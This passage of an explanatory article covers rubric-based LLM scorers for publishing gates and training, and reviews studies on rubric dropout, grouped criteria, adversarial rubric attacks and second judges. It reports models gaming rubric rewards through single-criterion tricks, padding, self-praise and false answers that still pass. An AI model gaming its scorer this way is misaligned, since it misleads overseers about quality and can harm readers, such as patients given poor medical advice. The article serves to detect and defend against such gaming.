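| Better drafts, stricter scorer | 60% | 70% | 90% | 91% | 180 | 80 |
| Worse drafts, more lenient scorer | 20% | 94% | 66% | 41% | 12 | 128 |

In the second row, the writing model has improved, but the publisher discards three times as many good drafts as before. In the third, most published articles are bad. A manager who saw only the rejection rate would think nothing had changed in either case.

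The two changes could coincide by chance, for example if a provider updates the writing model and the judge in the same month. A publisher can also make them coincide by adjusting the pass mark whenever the rejection rate moves. If the drafts get worse and more of them fail, lowering the mark brings the rate back to 54% and removes the only visible sign of the decline.

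## Which defences keep the score tied to quality?

Most defences with published test results are for training, where a scorer grades so many answers that its weaknesses soon matter. A publisher that rents its writing model can use some of them, but the results may not apply to a gate, where the pressure on the score comes from retries, prompt changes and choosing among drafts, and is usually weaker.

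### Hiding part of the rubric

In ordinary rubric training, a trick that satisfies one criterion raises the reward at every step. A model that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can earn the points for "well organised" whatever the answer says. *Rubric Dropout* tests a defence that removes a random share of the criteria at each training step, keeps at least three and calculates the reward from those. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

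Suppose two answers each lead the average answer by 10 points. One owes its whole lead to a single criterion, and the other leads by 1 point on each of ten criteria. If training drops each criterion with probability f, the lead varies from step to step:

**variance of the lead = f × (1 − f) × sum of (lead on each criterion)²**

With f at 0.5, both answers lead by 5 points on average. But the lead that depends on one criterion is either 10 or 0, so its standard deviation is 5, while the broad lead has a standard deviation of 1.6. Noise slows learning, so dropout should slow a model's progress towards single-criterion tricks more than towards better answers. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

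They trained models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the scorer. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger "gold" judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to separate test questions. The researchers tracked two measures:

**proxy–gold gap = training scorer's score − gold judge's score**

**overclaim = share of criteria that the training scorer accepts and the gold judge rejects**

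A change in the gap between the training scorer's score and the gold score is more informative than the gap's size. If a scorer always scores drafts 10 points too high, the gap stays constant, and a constant error can't make the gold score fall while the training scorer's score rises. In medicine without dropout, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training scorer's score rose to 72%.

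The table shows averages over steps 400 to 600 for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine: gold score | Medicine: gap | Medicine: overclaim | Science: gold score | Science: gap | Science: overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.7 | 38.9 | 56.8 | 29.9 | 29.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 |

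The 7-point gain in science is fairly convincing, but the 2-point gain in medicine could be chance. The researchers repeated only one run, which used a 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria dropped. It averaged 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other. With all the criteria kept, the model averaged 23.2, so dropping half of them appeared to add 3 points in one run and none in the other.

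Dropout also slows the decline without stopping it. In science, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The peak without dropout was 67.5, about 10 points above the average late in training with dropout. Stopping near that peak would therefore have helped more than dropout did, but finding it would have required a gold judge.

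A variant called Block Dropout handles rubrics that state the same requirement twice. If training drops each of two near-duplicate criteria independently half the time, it drops both only a quarter of the time. Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops each group as a unit. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the main comparisons, although ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher in an earlier pair of runs on the 4-billion-parameter medical model.

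Ordinary dropout of criteria adds almost no compute, because the scorer already grades the whole rubric in one call. But removing 60% of the criteria lowered the medical score to 27.7, perhaps because the rest no longer covered everything that makes an answer good.

Random dropout would be a poor rule for a publishing gate because the same draft could pass once and fail the next time. The nearest equivalent is to leave some criteria out of the feedback to the writing model but use all of them in the final score. That might discourage revisions that fix only the listed faults, but this prediction extrapolates from the training results.

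### Criteria that must hold together

Draft A passes the example gate because good style and structure make up for poor accuracy. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines what a model learns when its reward allows this kind of compensation. It uses two HealthBench scores. Coverage measures how well an answer meets the criteria written for that conversation. Appropriateness uses criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or hard to find in the text.

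Training on a weighted sum raised a 4-billion-parameter model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

The study's remedy is a protocol-level rubric. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task, such as ruling out an emergency, investigating the symptoms and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's points if the answer does something unacceptable, such as delaying urgent care.

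Suppose a group of three equally weighted criteria is worth 30 points. Under a weighted sum, learning to meet one criterion adds 10 points regardless of the other two. Under grouping, it adds 30 points multiplied by the chance that the answer meets the other two. If those chances are independent, the gain is 1.2 points when each is 20% and 24.3 points when each is 90%. Grouping therefore rewards completing a stage far more than meeting an easy criterion in isolation.

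| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Protocol-level rubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |

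Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the weighted sum caused part of the loss. Shorter answers hardly helped. A judge that read the whole checklist and gave one overall score did as well as the full method, and this is easier for small teams because it needs no groups or failure clauses. But in science, neither of these simpler changes recovered more than 3.2 points of an 11.2-point loss, while the protocol-level rubric recovered 7.5.

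These results complicate Dawes's case for adding up separate verdicts. His students and patients weren't adjusting to his formula, but a model in training adjusts to its reward at every step. A weighted sum may therefore work well for drafts in general but badly for drafts from a model that has been tuned to it.

The protocol-level rubric does not solve the main problem, since the model trained with it still scores 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. Points from different groups still add up, so extra material still earns reward, and answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 9,800. Language models gave all these scores. Fine-tuning on a published set of good answers, with no rubric reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3 but lowered the model's score on a medical exam from 65.2 to 59.5.

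The study also includes a test that any publisher could copy without training a model. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Under the weighted sum, mentioning a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Under the protocol-level rubric, the mention raised the reward by 2.2 points and the deletion lowered it by 2.2. An editor could delete the central fact from 20 good drafts and count how many still pass.

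### Attacking a rubric before using it

A more demanding test is to have a model write the worst draft that will still pass. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) did this with 169 questions that press for a definite answer the supplied sources can't support. One asks for a single percentage for the chance that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The sources report no prevention trials, so an honest answer has to explain that the figure can't be calculated.

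In the test, one model writes a rubric from the question and sources. An attacker model reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as high as possible, honest or not. A judge scores that answer and a prepared honest one. A verifier model checks the attacker's answer against a hidden list of permitted and forbidden claims. The rubric fails if the attacker's answer breaks those rules and still scores at least as high as the honest one. In the ivermectin case, the rubric gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant a lack of effect. The attacker's answer scored 100 and the honest one scored 36.

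Rubrics from 11 models failed on 8% to 26% of 150 questions. On 45 questions chosen for difficulty, the failure rate was 36% to 98%. Rubrics built from the hidden lists never failed on those 45, but the verifier used the same lists, so this isn't an independent check.

Specific criteria didn't always help. On the hard questions, a generic rubric that favoured decisive, well-cited answers failed 64% of the time, and seven of the 11 models failed more often. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from a specific criterion exactly which false claim to make. Telling the models to reward faithful use of evidence lowered the failure rate for all three models they tried, but the best still failed on 22% of the hard questions.

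The measured failure rates depend heavily on the verifier. Using the same rubrics, answers and scores, three verifiers put one model's failure rate at 33%, 67% and 76%. The verifier that gave 33% had agreed with a human rater on 38 of 40 other answers, so good agreement on a small sample didn't establish how common the failures were.

Without an attacker, the rubrics did much better. A model that never saw the rubric wrote five answers to each of 18 hard questions, and the judge picked the highest-scoring answer to each. The pick was honest for all 13 questions that had at least one honest answer; the other five had none. This suggests that choosing among a few ordinary drafts is safer than letting the writer see the rubric and aim for it, although with only 13 cases the true failure rate could still be around 20%.

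Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use attacks to repair a rubric before training starts. In one of their examples, a rubric for a question about France's capital checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. In their method, RubricArmor, an attacker writes such an answer, and a separate judge, which can't see the rubric, confirms that the fault is real and serious. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds and ends early after three without a change.

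The repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults instead of writing an answer. Asking a model to criticise its own rubric therefore seems much less useful than making it produce a bad answer that passes. The repairs mostly improved existing criteria, and the average rubric for one set of questions grew only from 4.36 criteria to 4.66.

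Yang and colleagues also trained three small models on the repaired rubrics, and these rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. Some of those comparisons adjusted for length and formatting, so longer answers can't explain the whole gain. But the results are only indirect evidence of less reward hacking. The judge that confirms the faults can be wrong, and its errors become part of the rubric.

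The method takes many model calls for each rubric. The total becomes large when every question has its own rubric, but a publisher with one fixed rubric would need to run it only at the start and after each major change.

### Rubrics that change with the writer

Repairs made before training can't cover tricks that emerge later, so some developers add criteria as training goes on. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) train a model to write long research answers with citations. They start with criteria drawn from web search results and keep these throughout. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads the model's latest answers and proposes new criteria to reward strengths and penalise tricks that the rubric doesn't yet cover. For instance, if the model copies source text word for word to make its citations look accurate, a new criterion can penalise the copying.

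The software then deletes any added criterion on which all the answers score the same, and keeps those with the widest spread of scores. This makes sense in training, where a criterion that every answer meets doesn't help rank the answers. It would be dangerous at a gate, because if no draft had contained an invented quotation for a month, the software would delete the criterion against them even though the publisher still needed it.

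The final training stage raised the model's average score on four outside benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. That stage also rewarded formatting, searching and citing, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the gain came from the changing rubric. Shao and colleagues used 27,000 hours of GPU time for the final run, far more than a small publisher could afford.

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, compare changing and fixed rubrics more directly. At each step, a model compares eight answers from the current version of the writing model with eight from an earlier or original version, and turns the differences into about eight new criteria. Updating the rubric this way gave results up to 8% better than fixed rubrics. It could also catch self-praise that develops during training, such as an answer that opens by calling its own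 advice the most relevant, because the earlier version's answers would contain less of it.

Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. The proof assumes that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, and the reply about the baby's fever is a reason to doubt that assumption.

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) argues that an evaluator should change along with the writer so that it can still distinguish between the writer's answers. One objection is that scores then stop being comparable over time. If the average falls from 0.78 to 0.74 after a publisher adds three criteria, the drop may reflect worse writing or a stricter rubric.

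One way to keep scores comparable when the rubric changes is to keep a fixed set for comparison. Rezaei and colleagues measured progress on test questions whose human-written rubrics never changed. A publisher could score a monthly sample with its original rubric, and rescore its anchor set whenever the criteria change to see whether the pass mark should move. Even a fixed rubric doesn't guarantee comparable scores, because a writing model that has learned to exploit it can get the same score, say 0.80, with worse drafts than before.

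The fixed rubric also keeps its original gaps. If it never penalised self-praise, the score won't rise when the writer stops praising itself. Editors' verdicts are therefore a better basis for long-term comparison than any version of the rubric.

### Checks from outside the gate

Training experiments give good support for using a second judge that comes from another model family and is kept out of the optimisation. In *Rubric Dropout*, only such a judge revealed that the medical model had stopped improving. The choice of family seems to matter, because in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* a judge from the same family as the training scorer also detected the fall in appropriateness but made it look smaller. When a judge from another family failed an answer on one of the physicians' criteria, the same-family judge passed it about a quarter of the time before training and nearly half the time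 afterwards.

The second judge's scores have to be kept out of prompt selection. If an editor starts choosing prompts because they raise those scores, the choice will begin to favour prompts that benefit from the second judge's mistakes too.

Judging answers without the rubric can catch faults that no criterion mentions. After the weighted-sum training in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared answers from the trained and untrained models without seeing a rubric. In medicine, they preferred the untrained model's answers 66% and 94% of the time, which confirmed the problem. But in science, one judge preferred the untrained model's answers 1% of the time and the other 90%. A single judge's overall impression is therefore a good reason for an editor to check a draft, but not enough to decide its quality.

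The main evidence for separate contexts, in which the scorer never sees its earlier exchanges with the writer, is Pan and colleagues' essay experiment with older models. The argument for capping retries is based on programming tests and arithmetic. The right cap depends on a publisher's topics and costs, so one copied from another system may not work.

Regular human audits use ordinary sampling statistics. They are the only one of these checks that measures drafts against the standard the gate is meant to enforce, because the others compare one model's ratings with another's. However, audits are expensive, and editors' judgements differ.

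### Defending the example gate

A small team could add the defences in the order below, starting with those that show whether the later ones work.

| Order | Step | What it measures or changes | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Editors read 100 passed and 100 rejected drafts | First-draft quality, outgoing quality, sensitivity and specificity | Sampling statistics |
| 2 | Fresh context for the scorer and a cap on retries | How many chances a bad draft gets to pass | Programming tests, an essay experiment and arithmetic |
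| 3 | Attack the rubric and group its criteria | Which faults a draft can make up for elsewhere | Training experiments |
| 4 | A second judge reads a monthly sample, with and without the rubric | Whether the score is moving away from an outside opinion | Training experiments |
| 5 | Dropout or evolving criteria | What the writing model learns | Training experiments; only for teams that train their own model |

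The audit comes first because without it the team wouldn't know that 26% of its published articles are bad. The team can then use the same 200 drafts, with their verdicts, as the anchor set.

The changes in step 2 require almost no extra time or money. The software should also block repeat scoring of unchanged drafts. With at most two tries per topic, the example publisher gets 657 articles, of which 69% are good. If that leaves too many bad articles, the publisher can keep to one try per topic.

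For step 3, an editor or a model writes ten bad drafts designed to pass, and the team rewrites the criteria that let them through. The team can then put accuracy and sourcing in one group worth 55 points, with a minimum grade of 0.7 for each, and the other three criteria in a group worth 45, with a minimum of 0.5 for each. A draft earns a group's points only if it meets every minimum in that group, and it needs the points from both groups to reach a pass mark of 0.75. The inaccurate Draft A loses the 55 points and scores 0.45, while the reliable but dull Draft B meets every minimum and scores 1.

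Both verdicts now look right, but each of the five minimums, like a veto, can wrongly reject a good draft. If the scorer is 95% accurate on each minimum, as assumed in the earlier veto example, it would reject 23% of the drafts that deserve to pass, compared with 15% now. The team should test the new rule on the audited drafts before adopting it. If the results imply that the gate would pass 60 bad drafts instead of 120, and 320 good ones instead of 340, the share of passed drafts that are good would rise from 74% to 84%.

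In step 4, the team tracks the gap between the two judges. Suppose that in January the gate's scorer credits passed drafts with 80% of the criteria and the second judge credits them with 70%. By March the first figure has risen to 86% and the second has fallen to 64%, so the gap has grown from 10 points to 22. The team should stop tuning its prompt, rescore the anchors with both judges to check that neither judge has changed, and have editors read a new sample. If the second judge costs 20 times as much per draft, as in *Rubric Dropout*, checking 50 drafts with it costs as much as scoring all 1,000 at the gate.

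A team that rents its writing model can stop there. One that trains its own should try dropout before evolving criteria. Dropout needs only a small change to the reward calculation, while evolving criteria need another model to read the answers and write new criteria throughout training. With either method, the team should save versions of the model during training and use the second judge to help choose which to keep, since the last may not be the best.
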